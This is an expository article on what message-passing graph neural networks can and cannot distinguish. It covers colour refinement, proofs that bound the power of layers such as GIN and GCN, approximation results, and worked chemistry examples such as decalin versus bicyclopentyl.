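# What Message-Passing Graph Neural Networks Can and Cannot Compute

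## How a message-passing network turns a graph into an answer

A graph neural network is a neural network whose input is a graph, meaning a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. The standard form, the message-passing network, gives every node a vector of numbers and recomputes it several times from the vectors of the neighbouring nodes. If the question concerns the whole graph, the network then pools all the node vectors into one answer. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, named the scheme when they found that at least eight published models were variants of it. Which functions of a graph such a network can compute, with any setting of its parameters, is a largely mathematical question, separate from how well the network trains.

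Many of the examples come from chemistry, because a molecule is naturally a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Gilmer and colleagues worked on QM9, a collection of about 134,000 small organic molecules with up to nine atoms other than hydrogen. For each molecule it lists 13 properties, such as the energy needed to break the molecule up, computed with an approximate quantum-mechanical simulation. Simulating one nine-atom molecule took about an hour on a single processor core, and the networks ran some 300,000 times faster. In 2017 their best network matched the simulation on 11 of the 13 properties to within the error chemists consider acceptable. Networks that received the atoms and bonds but not the atoms' positions in space reached that accuracy on 5.

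Other tasks of this kind require a yes-or-no answer about a whole molecule. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) lists toxicity (the Tox21 dataset) and passage through the blood-brain barrier (BBBP). It also notes that fingerprints, fixed-length lists of the substructures in a molecule, remain a strong baseline and can beat a trained network when data are few. Graph neural networks can still be useful in practice. In *Transfer learning enables discovery of sub-micromolar antibacterials for ESKAPE pathogens*, researchers used them to screen over a billion compounds and picked 156 candidates; 54% of the compounds they tested were active against *E. coli*. Outside chemistry, *GraphBench* (2025), a benchmark suite with tasks on nodes, edges and whole graphs, covers electronic circuits, chip design and combinatorial optimisation.

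### Graphs and the numbering of their nodes

Each node $v$ of a graph carries a feature vector $x_v$, which in a molecule might encode the chemical element. To store a graph with $n$ nodes, a computer numbers the nodes and keeps two matrices. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and a 0 otherwise. The matrix $X$ has one feature vector per row. The numbering is arbitrary, and different numberings can give different adjacency matrices for the same graph. For example, a path of three nodes has the edges 1–2 and 2–3 if the middle node is number 2, but the edges 1–2 and 1–3 if the middle node is number 1.

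Two graphs are isomorphic if some one-to-one matching of their nodes preserves both the edges and the features. In terms of the tables, a permutation matrix $P$ (a matrix that reorders rows) turns $(A, X)$ into $(PAP^\top, PX)$. As Sverdlov (2026), in *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks*, sets out, a function $F$ that answers a question about the whole graph should therefore satisfy

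$$F(PAP^\top, PX) = F(A, X)$$

for every $P$. This is permutation invariance. A function that gives one answer per node should instead reorder its answers along with the nodes, $F(PAP^\top, PX) = P\,F(A, X)$, a property that goes by the name of equivariance.

An ordinary feed-forward network that reads the adjacency matrix entry by entry has neither property. Nine atoms can be numbered in 362,880 ways, and nothing in the network's design ensures the same answer for all of them. One can train it on many renumbered copies of each molecule and hope that it learns to ignore the order, and Gilmer and colleagues note that an earlier chemical model depended on this. Grohe (2021), in *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, presents graph neural networks as the solution, since their design guarantees invariance before any training.

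### The layer and the readout

Message passing starts from the features, $h_v^{(0)} = x_v$. Layer $t$ then computes, for every node $v$ with neighbours $N(v)$,

$$m_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{AGG}_t\,\{\!\{\, M_t(h_v^{(t-1)}, h_u^{(t-1)}) : u \in N(v) \,\}\!\}, \qquad h_v^{(t)} = U_t\big(h_v^{(t-1)}, m_v^{(t)}\big).$$

The message function $M_t$ produces one vector for each neighbour. The aggregation $\mathrm{AGG}_t$, typically a sum, a mean or an entry-by-entry maximum, condenses these messages into a single vector, and the update function $U_t$ combines the result with the node's previous vector. The double braces denote a multiset, a collection without order in which an element may occur several times, so that two neighbours with equal vectors still count as two. Where edges have features of their own, such as the type of a chemical bond, these enter $M_t$ as a further argument. After the last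 layer $T$, a readout pools the node vectors of the whole graph:

$$h_G = \mathrm{READOUT}\,\{\!\{\, h_v^{(T)} : v \in V \,\}\!\}.$$

When the task is to label each node, for example with the topic of each paper in a citation network, the model skips the readout and uses the vectors $h_v^{(T)}$ directly.

In practice $M_t$ and $U_t$ are small neural networks whose parameters are set by training. All nodes in a layer share these parameters, node numbers appear nowhere in the equations, and the aggregation and readout ignore the order of their inputs, so the result is invariant to renumbering the nodes. Sharing parameters also lets the same trained network run on graphs of any size. After $T$ layers, a node's vector depends only on nodes at most $T$ edges away.

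The condition on the aggregation constrains design. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, tried an aggregation based on an LSTM, a network that reads its inputs in sequence. Because neighbours have no natural sequence, they fed the neighbours to the LSTM in random order, which makes the output depend on chance.

Theoretical work often uses a simpler form of the layer. Grohe drops $M_t$ when a message depends only on the neighbour's vector, because the previous layer's update can compute the message in advance, and always aggregates by summing. The layer becomes $h_v^{(t)} = U_t(h_v^{(t-1)}, \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(t-1)})$. This form is still expressive. Vasileiou, Cervino and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Learning Should Move Beyond Restrictive Views of Spectral and Message-Passing GNNs*, point out that a single message-passing layer can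 approximate any continuous function of a neighbourhood that ignores the order of the neighbours, provided the inputs stay in a bounded range of fixed dimension. The deeper limits of these networks must therefore come from the fact that each update receives only a multiset of vectors, with no record of which neighbour is which or how the neighbours are joined to one another.

### Four standard layers

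Most experiments use one of four layers. In the formulas, $W$ is a matrix of trained weights and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry, such as the ReLU, $\max(0, x)$.

- GCN, the graph convolutional network of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, sums over the neighbours and the node itself with weights that shrink as degrees grow: $h_v' = \sigma\big(W \sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} h_u / \sqrt{\tilde d_v \tilde d_u}\big)$, where $\tilde d$ is the number of neighbours plus one.
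- GraphSAGE, from Hamilton and colleagues, aggregates the neighbours by a mean or a maximum and places the result beside the node's own vector: $h_v' = \sigma\big(W[\,h_v,\ \mathrm{AGG}\{\!\{h_u\}\!\}\,]\big)$.
- GAT, the graph attention network of Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, takes a weighted sum $h_v' = \sigma\big(\sum_u \alpha_{vu} W h_u\big)$ over the neighbours and the node itself, with weights $\alpha_{vu}$ that add up to 1 and that the layer computes from the vectors of the two nodes.
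- GIN, the graph isomorphism network of Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful Are Graph Neural Networks?*, adds the neighbours up and applies a small feed-forward network: $h_v' = \mathrm{MLP}\big((1+\epsilon)\,h_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u\big)$, with $\epsilon$ a fixed or trained number.

In *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation*, Navuluru, Das and colleagues (2026) write GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE, GIN and some 200 other architectures in one notation. GCN and GAT differ in whether the edge weights are fixed by the graph or vary with the node vectors. GraphSAGE and GIN differ in how they scale the neighbours' contribution and how they treat the node's own vector.

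Theorems do not always describe these layers exactly. Xu and colleagues model GCN as a plain mean over the node and its neighbours, whereas the rule of Kipf and Welling also weights each neighbour by that neighbour's degree; the two agree when all nodes have the same degree. Hamilton and colleagues ran GraphSAGE on a random sample of neighbours (25 at one depth and 10 at the other) to reduce computation, and most of the theory leaves out this sampling.

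### A calculation by hand

For example, we give every node in a three-node path and in a triangle the feature 1. Each layer adds the neighbours' values to the node's own, as in GIN with $\epsilon = 0$ and without the feed-forward network. The readout sums the final node values.

| | Path (end, middle, end) | Triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| After round 1 | 2, 3, 2 | 3, 3, 3 |
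| After round 2 | 5, 7, 5 | 9, 9, 9 |
| Sum readout | 17 | 27 |

The network separates the two graphs. After the first round, a node $v$ with $d_v$ neighbours holds the value $d_v + 1$. In the second round, that value goes to the node itself and to each of its $d_v$ neighbours, so it enters the total $d_v + 1$ times. The readout is therefore $\sum_v (d_v+1)^2$, which is $4 + 9 + 4 = 17$ for the path and $9 + 9 + 9 = 27$ for the triangle.

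This particular network therefore gives the same answer for any two graphs with the same list of degrees. For example, 2-methylpentane and 3-methylpentane are different molecules with the same formula, C₆H₁₄, and slightly different boiling points. Each carbon skeleton has one atom with three carbon neighbours, two atoms with two, and three atoms with one, so the readout is $16 + 9 + 9 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 46$ for both.

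A third round separates them, with totals of 132 and 134. Squaring each node's value after the second round also does, without a third round, giving totals of 382 and 392. The tie at 46 therefore came from that network's depth and choice of functions, not from a limit of message passing.

### Three meanings of "expressive power"

Invariance determines which inputs must receive the same answer but does not constrain the rest. Even a network that returns 0 for every graph is invariant. "Expressive power" is the usual name for what a class of networks can do beyond being invariant, but authors use the phrase for three different things.

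A class of networks distinguishes two graphs $G$ and $H$ if some network in the class gives them different outputs. Different pairs may need different networks. Showing that message passing cannot separate two graphs therefore requires ruling out every choice of functions and every depth, which the tie at 46 did not do. Xu and colleagues observe that a network that mapped every two non-isomorphic graphs to different vectors would solve the graph isomorphism problem, for which they knew of no polynomial-time algorithm. Message-passing networks can distinguish exactly the pairs of graphs that colour refinement can. The next section explains this procedure, which is much older and needs less computation.

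A class of networks approximates a target function $f$ to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, on graphs up to a given size, if some network in the class stays within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ on all these graphs. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the equivalence between graph isomorphism testing and function approximation with GNNs* that, for graphs with a fixed number $n$ of nodes, a class's ability to approximate functions is closely tied to its ability to distinguish graphs. Suppose the features come from a finite set. A class that can approximate every invariant function can approximate, to within 0.1, the function that is 1 on copies of a graph $G$ and 0 elsewhere. This approximation separates $G$ from every other graph.

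Conversely, suppose that for each $H$ not isomorphic to $G$ the class contains a function $h_{G,H}$ with different values on the two. The sum $s$ of $|h_{G,H}(\cdot) - h_{G,H}(G)|$ over all such $H$ is zero on copies of $G$ and at least some $\delta > 0$ on every other graph, because there are only finitely many graphs. The function $\max(0,\, 1 - s/\delta)$ is therefore 1 on copies of $G$ and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying each such function by the value of $f$ on its graph and adding the results gives $f$. This takes at most two feed-forward layers on top of the original class, or three when the features vary continuously.

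The argument proves little more than existence because it uses a separate switch for every graph, and there are 274,668 non-isomorphic graphs on nine nodes even without features.

The theorem does not apply directly to message-passing networks because they do not separate all graphs, but a weaker version does. Under mild conditions, a class of networks can approximate any function that takes the same value on graphs the class cannot separate. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) credits this result to Azizian and Lelarge and to Geerts and Reutter. For graphs of bounded size, the pairs of graphs a class can separate therefore largely determine which functions it can approximate.

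Uniform computation requires one fixed network that is correct on graphs of every size. In *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes*, Nerem, Black and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways to approximate a target $T$. Approximation at fixed size allows a separate predictor $F_N$ for each number of nodes $N$, with $|F_N(G) - T(G)| \le \varepsilon$ on all graphs with $N$ nodes. Size-uniform approximation requires a single $F$ with $|F(G) - T(G)| \le \varepsilon$ on all graphs. The difference matters to them because people train networks on small graphs and run them on larger ones, for instance in combinatorial optimisation, where finding correct answers for large training examples may take too much computation. If no single network represents the function at all sizes, training on small graphs cannot produce one that is accurate at every size. Grohe similarly separates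 results about distinguishing graphs, where the network may depend on the size of the input, from the question of which functions on all graphs a network can express.

Deciding whether a graph has an even number of nodes illustrates all three meanings. If every node starts with the feature 1 and keeps it unchanged, a sum readout gives the number of nodes, $n$. The network therefore distinguishes any two graphs of different sizes, including any graph with an even number of nodes from any with an odd number. For graphs with at most $N$ nodes, a final feed-forward network can turn $n$ into the right answer by computing a function of $n$ that alternates between 0 and 1, using roughly one ReLU unit per possible node count.

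No fixed message-passing network with ReLU units and a sum readout can tell, for every $n$, whether a graph's number of nodes $n$ is even. On graphs without edges, all nodes end with the same vector, which does not depend on $n$, so the readout is $n$ times that vector. Applying a fixed ReLU network to the readout gives a piecewise linear function of $n$ with finitely many pieces. For large enough $n$, this function is a single straight line, which cannot stay near 1 at even $n$ and near 0 at odd $n$.

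## The limit set by colour refinement

Colour refinement, a procedure for showing that two graphs are not isomorphic, is decades older than message-passing networks. Stephen Unger used it in a 1964 program for comparing graphs. A year later H. L. Morgan published it as part of a technique, developed at Chemical Abstracts Service, for giving each chemical structure a unique machine-readable description. It is commonly called 1-WL after Boris Weisfeiler and Andrey Leman, although Grohe points out that their 1968 paper introduced a stronger version that colours pairs of nodes. Graph isomorphism software still uses colour refinement as a subroutine.

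### The procedure

The procedure runs on both graphs at once. "Colours" are only labels.

1. Every node starts with a colour that stands for its feature vector. If there are no features, all nodes start with the same colour.
2. In each round, every node $v$ gets a new colour that depends on its old colour and on the multiset of its neighbours' old colours:
$$c^{(t+1)}(v) = \mathrm{HASH}\big(c^{(t)}(v),\ \{\!\{\, c^{(t)}(u) : u \in N(v) \,\}\!\}\big).$$
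HASH gives each distinct pair a colour of its own, and the same pair gets the same colour in both graphs.
3. If some colour now occurs more often in one graph than in the other, the graphs are not isomorphic and the procedure stops.
4. If the round has not split any group of equally coloured nodes, the procedure stops without a verdict, because further rounds would only rename the colours.

A finding in step 3 that the graphs are not isomorphic is always correct, because an isomorphism would match every node with a node of the same colour. Stopping at step 4 does not settle whether the graphs are isomorphic, so the pseudocode in Sato's (2020) *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* returns "possibly isomorphic".

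Each new colour includes the old one, so nodes with different colours never share a colour later. Groups of same-coloured nodes can therefore only split, and on a graph with $n$ nodes the colouring settles in at most $n-1$ rounds. Some graphs need all $n-1$. A good implementation runs in time proportional to $(n+m)\log n$, where $m$ is the number of edges.

The two hexanes of the previous section make a small example. The carbon skeleton of 3-methylpentane is a tree with a centre and three legs of lengths 1, 2 and 2. In 2-methylpentane the legs have lengths 1, 1 and 3. All atoms start with the same colour, and the first round colours each by its degree. The two lists of degrees agree, so the procedure continues. After the second round a colour records a node's own degree and the degrees of its neighbours:

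| Own degree; neighbours' degrees | Legs 1, 2, 2 | Legs 1, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3; {1, 2, 2} | 1 node | none |
| 3; {1, 1, 2} | none | 1 node |
| 2; {1, 3} | 2 nodes | none |
| 2; {2, 3} | none | 1 node |
| 2; {1, 2} | none | 1 node |
| 1; {3} | 1 node | 2 nodes |
| 1; {2} | 2 nodes | 1 node |

The centres alone settle the matter: one has neighbours of degrees 1, 2 and 2, the other of degrees 1, 1 and 2.

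Colour refinement distinguishes any two non-isomorphic trees. The share of $n$-node graphs that it cannot distinguish from some other non-isomorphic graph shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. Molecules are not random graphs, however, and colour refinement can fail on them because of their repeated rings. In Sato's example, it cannot distinguish decalin from bicyclopentyl, which has the same formula, C₁₀H₁₈. The ten carbon atoms form two six-membered rings that share a bond in decalin, and two five-membered rings joined by a bond in bicyclopentyl.

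Both molecules have two junction carbons, four carbons adjacent to a junction, and four outer carbons. A junction carbon is bonded to the other junction and two adjacent carbons, an adjacent carbon to one junction and one outer carbon, and an outer carbon to one adjacent and one outer carbon. Because the groups have the same sizes and the same kinds of neighbours in both molecules, colour refinement cannot distinguish the molecules, however many rounds it runs. Adding the hydrogen atoms does not help, because carbons in matching groups have the same number of them. Regular graphs are a more extreme case, in which all nodes have the same colour after every round.

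### Why no message-passing network separates more

Xu and colleagues and, independently, Morris, Ritzert and colleagues (2018), in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*, proved that a message-passing network never distinguishes two graphs that colour refinement does not. The proof is an induction on the layers. The claim is that, for any two nodes $u$ and $v$, in the same graph or in different ones,

$$c^{(t)}(u) = c^{(t)}(v) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad h_u^{(t)} = h_v^{(t)}.$$

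At $t=0$ this holds because the initial colours stand for the features. Suppose it holds for $t$, and let $u$ and $v$ have the same colour after round $t+1$. Then they had the same colour after round $t$, and their neighbours can be paired so that the two nodes in each pair also had the same colour after round $t$. By assumption, $u$ and $v$ have equal vectors after round $t$, and so do the two neighbours in each pair. Both nodes therefore receive the same multiset of messages, the aggregation produces the same vector for each, and the update function, given the same inputs, returns the same result.

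If colour refinement cannot separate two graphs within $T$ rounds, their nodes can be paired so that both nodes in each pair have the same colour after $T$ rounds. After $T$ layers, both graphs therefore have the same multiset of node vectors, and the readout gives the same output for both.

The argument assumes only that the message, aggregation and update functions give equal outputs for equal inputs. It therefore holds for any width, any weights and exact real arithmetic, and even for functions that no neural network could compute. More training data cannot help, because the network always gives decalin and bicyclopentyl the same output. If it is trained to output 1 for decalin and 0 for bicyclopentyl, its error will be at least 0.5 on one of them.

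The argument applies unchanged to attention, because the weights in GAT depend only on the vectors of a node and its neighbours. GCN's weights also depend on the neighbour's degree, which colour refinement records only after the first round, so $T$ layers of GCN separate at most what $T+1$ rounds separate.

*Expressiveness and Approximation Properties of Graph Neural Networks* (Geerts and Reutter, 2022) gives a general method for this kind of check. The designer of a new architecture writes each layer as a formula with explicit node indices and sums. If two indices are enough and every sum runs over the current node's neighbours, colour refinement bounds the architecture's power to distinguish nodes and graphs, and the nesting depth of the sums gives the number of rounds.

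A layer that multiplies the features by the third power of the adjacency matrix needs only two indices at a time, even though it sums over all walks $v$–$u$–$w$–$z$, which involve four. The sums can be done one after another, each over the neighbours of a single node, so three rounds of colour refinement bound what the layer can distinguish. A layer that weights each edge by the number of triangles containing it needs three indices at once, because the third corner must be a neighbour of both ends, and it can go beyond colour refinement.

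Spectral networks are also subject to this limit. They do not look like message passing, because they apply a learned function to the eigenvalues of a matrix such as the adjacency matrix. But Vasileiou and colleagues proved that spectral networks with linear filters, the usual kind, distinguish the same graphs as message-passing networks, provided message passing can compute multiplication by the chosen matrix.

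### Networks that reach the limit

The converse needs assumptions, because some functions lose information. Xu and colleagues require the aggregation, the update and the readout to be injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. They also assume that the features come from a countable set, such as the chemical elements. Under these assumptions, a network with $K$ layers separates any two graphs that colour refinement separates in round $K$.

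The proof is again by induction, this time showing that nodes with different colours always have different vectors. Suppose this is true after $t$ layers, and let two nodes have different colours after round $t+1$. Then they differed in their own colours after round $t$ or in the multisets of their neighbours' colours. By assumption, they also differ in their own vectors or in the multisets of their neighbours' vectors. Because the layer's functions are injective, the new vectors differ too. After $K$ layers, the two graphs therefore have different multisets of node vectors, and an injective readout gives different outputs.

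Xu and colleagues designed GIN to meet these conditions. Its update applies a small feed-forward network to $(1+\epsilon)\,h_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u$. The sum can identify the neighbours because, for neighbourhoods of bounded size, one can encode the possible vectors as rational numbers $f(x)$ such that different multisets have different sums. The factor $1+\epsilon$ separates the node from its neighbours. Suppose a node $c$ with neighbours $X$ and a node $c'$ with neighbours $X'$ gave the same total. Then

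$$\epsilon\,\big(f(c)-f(c')\big) = \Big(f(c') + \sum_{x \in X'} f(x)\Big) - \Big(f(c) + \sum_{x \in X} f(x)\Big).$$

The right-hand side is rational. If $\epsilon$ is irrational and $f(c) \neq f(c')$, the left-hand side is irrational, which is a contradiction. So $f(c) = f(c')$, and hence $c = c'$. The two neighbour sums are then equal, which gives $X = X'$.

Setting $\epsilon = 0$ can lose information. If the two ends of a single edge have different features $a$ and $b$, both compute $f(a)+f(b)$ and have the same vector from then on, although colour refinement still distinguishes them. Xu and colleagues consider the affected graphs somewhat contrived.

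The small feed-forward network in GIN has to undo one layer's encoding and apply the next, but it can only approximate the functions that do this in the proof. Approximation is enough if the graphs have bounded size and the features come from a finite set, because only finitely many inputs then occur and a close enough approximation keeps their outputs distinct.

Morris and colleagues reached the limit with a plainer layer, $\sigma\big(h_v W_1 + \sum_{u} h_u W_2\big)$, which has no feed-forward network inside it. For any given graph, they constructed weights that reproduce its colouring round by round. These weights keep the vectors of different colours linearly independent, so a matrix can turn each colour's vector into one with a single 1 in that colour's position. The sum over the neighbours then lists the number of neighbours of each colour. In 3-methylpentane, after the first round,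 the centre has one neighbour of degree 1, two of degree 2 and none of degree 3, so its list is (1, 2, 0).

Nodes of different new colours have different lists, but these lists may not be linearly independent. The layer therefore turns each list into a single number, using its entries as digits in base $n$, here 6. The centre gets $1 + 2\cdot 6 = 13$, and the other three colours get 6, 36 and 37. Each unit of the layer then compares the number with a threshold and returns $1$ or $-1$. With thresholds between the numbers, plus one above them all, the outputs for the different colours form a triangular pattern and are linearly independent again, as the next round requires.

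The construction uses vectors of length at most $2n$ and, with ReLU units, two layers per round. The weights and width depend on the graph, so the construction does not provide one network for graphs of every size.

### Four other descriptions of the limit

Colour refinement has several equivalent descriptions, most of them older than graph neural networks. Each makes some limits easier to see.

The first replaces colours with trees. The tree for a node $v$ has $v$ at its root and $v$'s neighbours as the root's children. Each child in turn has all of its own neighbours as children, including its parent, and so on to depth $t$. Two nodes have the same colour after $t$ rounds exactly when their trees are the same. The output of a $t$-layer network at a node therefore depends only on that node's tree. A walk around a ring becomes a long branch, and nothing in the tree marks where the walk returns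 to its starting node. This is why the network cannot distinguish the five-membered rings of bicyclopentyl from the six-membered rings of decalin.

Logic gives another description. Two-variable counting logic, or C2, consists of the first-order formulas that use only two variables, which they may reuse, and quantifiers of the form "there are at least $k$ nodes such that". Colour refinement fails to separate two graphs exactly when they satisfy the same C2 sentences, a result that Grohe traces to Cai, Fürer and Immerman. For the hexanes, a separating sentence is

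$$\exists x\, \exists^{\ge 2} y\, \big(E(x,y) \wedge \neg \exists^{\ge 2} x\, E(y,x)\big),$$

where $E(x,y)$ means that an edge joins $x$ and $y$. In words, some node has at least two neighbours that are ends of the tree. This is true of 2-methylpentane and false of 3-methylpentane.

Grohe shows that the colours of single nodes correspond to only part of C2, graded modal logic, whose quantifiers range only over neighbours. For example, a node in a ring of five and a node in a ring of six always have the same colour, because each has two neighbours like itself. A C2 formula can tell them apart by counting the nodes that are not neighbours of $x$, which number two in the ring of five and three in the ring of six. In Grohe's terminology, 1-WL also counts non-neighbours and colour refinement does not, but both separate the same whole graphs. The numbering also varies between papers. The "2-WL"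 in Azizian and Lelarge's *Expressive Power of Invariant and Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (2020) separates the same graphs as 1-WL in most other papers.

A third description comes from optimisation. Colour refinement fails to separate two graphs exactly when they are fractionally isomorphic. Graphs with adjacency matrices $A$ and $B$ are isomorphic if some permutation matrix $P$ satisfies $PA = BP$, and fractionally isomorphic if some doubly stochastic matrix $D$ satisfies $DA = BD$. A doubly stochastic matrix has non-negative entries, and each of its rows and columns adds up to 1, so $D$ can match a node partly with several nodes instead of wholly with one.

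For decalin and bicyclopentyl, $D$ spreads each carbon evenly over the carbons of the same colour in the other molecule, with weight 1/2 for each junction carbon and 1/4 for each of the others. The equation $DA = BD$ then requires only that the edges between any two colour groups give the same total when counted from either side. Finding such a $D$ is a linear programming problem, which is solvable in polynomial time.

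The last description counts homomorphisms, maps from the nodes of a small pattern $F$ to the nodes of a graph that send edges to edges. Colour refinement fails to separate two graphs exactly when every tree $F$ has equally many homomorphisms into both. One direction follows from a short calculation. Fix a root $r$ of the tree, and let $F_1, \dots, F_k$ be the branches below it, with roots $r_1, \dots, r_k$. The number of homomorphisms that send $r$ to a node $v$ is

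$$\hom(F, v) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{u \in N(v)} \hom(F_i, u),$$

because each $r_i$ must go to a neighbour of $v$ and the branches do not constrain one another. This is message passing from the leaves of $F$ up to its root, so the colours determine the count.

For the hexanes, a path of two edges has 20 homomorphisms into each skeleton. A path of three edges has 38 into 3-methylpentane and 36 into 2-methylpentane. The totals that the hand-calculated network gave after its third round, 134 and 132, also differ by two. Counting patterns with cycles can distinguish more graphs. Every tree has the same number of homomorphisms into bicyclopentyl as into decalin, but a ring of five nodes has 20 into bicyclopentyl, ten for each five-membered ring, and none into decalin.

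### From separating graphs to approximating functions

On graphs of bounded size, the functions that a class of networks can approximate depend largely on which pairs of graphs it can separate. If the features also come from a finite set, only finitely many graphs occur. A feed-forward network on top of a single network that meets the conditions of Xu and colleagues can then produce every function that gives the same value to graphs that colour refinement cannot separate.

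When features vary continuously, as distances do, there are infinitely many graphs and this argument breaks down. Some network still separates each pair that colour refinement separates, but Azizian and Lelarge stress that each pair may need a different one. They obtained a single network from an extension of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. The standard theorem concerns a family of continuous functions on a compact set, which for feature vectors means a closed and bounded one. If the family contains the constants, is closed under sums and products, and includes, for any two points, a function that takes different values at them, it can approximate every continuous function on the set.

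Message-passing networks almost satisfy the conditions of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. Two networks can run side by side, and a feed-forward network on top can approximate the sum or product of their outputs. However, no network separates graphs that colour refinement cannot tell apart, so the proof treats such graphs as a single point. The theorem then shows that message-passing networks can approximate every continuous function that has the same value on indistinguishable graphs. Compactness ensures that finitely many separating networks are enough, and these can run side by side as one network.

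For classes that separate all non-isomorphic graphs, Chen and colleagues had extended their argument for finite features, using a more explicit construction. For each graph $G$, the function that is zero on copies of $G$ must now also be small only near those copies. Finitely many of the regions where these functions are small cover the compact set, and a feed-forward network blends the target's values across them.

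Geerts and Reutter took the number of layers into account. On graphs with $n$ nodes and features from a compact set, networks with $T$ layers can approximate a continuous function of a node if and only if it takes the same value on any two nodes with the same colour after $T$ rounds. With a readout, the same holds for functions of whole graphs, which must take the same value on any two graphs that $T$ rounds fail to separate. The node-level networks of Azizian and Lelarge end by adding a sum over all nodes to each node's vector, which gives every node global information, but Geerts and Reutter also covered networks without that step. In 2009, Scarselli and colleagues had already shown a weaker result, that an early graph neural network could approximate such functions in a probabilistic sense.

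The restrictions to bounded size and bounded features are both necessary. Even on a single node with one real feature $x$, a ReLU network cannot stay close to $x^2$ for all $x$, because it is piecewise linear. The proofs give no useful estimate of how large the network must be, and they do not show whether training would find the right weights.

They also do not guarantee that the network separates graphs by a useful margin. Colour refinement distinguishes any difference in features, however small, so two molecules whose atomic charges differ in the ninth decimal place get different colours. A network is continuous, so unless its weights are enormous, it gives the two molecules almost the same output. This usually helps prediction, since similar molecules tend to have similar properties, and Xu and colleagues list mapping similar structures to similar vectors as an advantage of networks over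 colour refinement. They left open how close together the vectors for different colours can be.

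## Regular graphs, connectivity and counting

The standard example of two graphs that no message-passing network can tell apart is a ring of six nodes and a pair of separate triangles. Both graphs have six nodes and six edges, and every node has two neighbours. If all nodes start with the value 1 and each layer adds the neighbours' values to the node's own, the values change as follows.

| | Hexagon | Two triangles |
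|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 1 |
| After round 1 | 3 at every node | 3 at every node |
| After round 2 | 9 at every node | 9 at every node |
| After round 3 | 27 at every node | 27 at every node |
| Sum readout | 162 | 162 |

The readouts would also agree under any other rule. As long as all twelve nodes have the same vector, each receives two copies of the same message and computes the same new vector, so any readout receives six copies of one vector from either graph. Pooling all of a graph's nodes in each layer and passing the result back to every node does not distinguish the graphs either, because the pooled vectors are the same.

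An edge joins each node's two neighbours in the triangles but not in the hexagon. Zhang and Li (2021), in *Nested Graph Neural Networks*, explain that the failure occurs because, in the trees that determine the node vectors, an edge between two neighbours looks the same as an edge to a new node.

### Regular graphs and crossed copies

The same argument covers every regular graph, meaning one in which all nodes have the same number $d$ of neighbours. With the rule above, each node holds $(d+1)^t$ after $t$ rounds, and the sum readout is $n(d+1)^t$. Whatever functions the network uses, its output on a regular graph without node features can depend only on $n$ and $d$. A message-passing network therefore gives the same output for all 510,489 connected graphs with 20 nodes and three neighbours per node.

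Two of these graphs are the carbon skeletons of molecules with the formula C₂₀H₂₀, which Sato uses as an example. Decaprismane has two rings of ten carbon atoms, with each atom bonded to its counterpart in the other ring. In dodecahedrane, the carbon atoms sit at the corners of a dodecahedron. Including the hydrogen atoms makes no difference, since every carbon atom has exactly one.

The failure can also occur in graphs that are not regular. Take two copies of any graph $G$ with an edge between nodes $u$ and $v$, and remove that edge from both. Then join $u$ in each copy to $v$ in the other. Every node still has copies of the same neighbours, so colour refinement gives it the same colour as its original in $G$. A message-passing network therefore gives the same output for the crossed pair as for two unmodified copies of $G$.

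If $G$ is connected and the edge lies on a cycle, the crossed copies form a connected graph, while the uncrossed copies form a disconnected one. For example, crossing two triangles produces a hexagon. Every connected graph that contains a cycle, regular or not, therefore yields a connected graph and a disconnected graph that the network cannot distinguish.

A message-passing network with a sum readout can decide whether a forest, a graph without cycles, is connected. A forest with $n$ nodes and $m$ edges has exactly $n - m$ connected components, and the network can compute this number by summing $1 - d_v/2$ over all nodes, where $d_v$ is the degree of node $v$.

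### Properties that message passing cannot decide

Garg, Jegelka and Jaakkola (2020), in *Generalization and Representational Limits of Graph Neural Networks*, say that a network decides a property if its outputs differ for any two graphs that differ in the property. A single pair of graphs that differ in a property but get equal outputs from every network in a class therefore shows that no network in the class can decide it. The hexagon and the triangles are such a pair for several properties. The carbon skeletons of decalin and bicyclopentyl, which colour refinement also fails to separate, are such a pair for some others.

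| | Hexagon | Two triangles | Decalin | Bicyclopentyl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Bipartite | yes | no | yes | no |
| Number of triangles | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Length of shortest cycle (girth) | 6 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Length of longest cycle | 6 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Number of cycles | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Two cycles share an edge | no | no | yes | no |

A graph is bipartite if its nodes can be split into two groups so that every edge runs between the groups, which is possible exactly when no cycle has odd length. The diameter of a graph is the largest distance between two nodes. The hexagon has diameter 3, while the two triangles have no finite diameter because they are not connected. The diameter also differs between the two connected C₂₀H₂₀ molecules, at 6 for decaprismane and 5 for dodecahedrane.

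Ordinary algorithms answer these questions easily. Breadth-first search checks connectivity by marking one node, then its neighbours, then theirs, and finally looking for unmarked nodes. Message passing can carry out every step except the choice of the first node, because nothing in a hexagon distinguishes one node from another. If the input already marks a node, three layers spread the mark to all six nodes of the hexagon but to only three nodes of the two triangles. Unique node identifiers, one of the remedies in a later section, help because they let the network single out a starting node.

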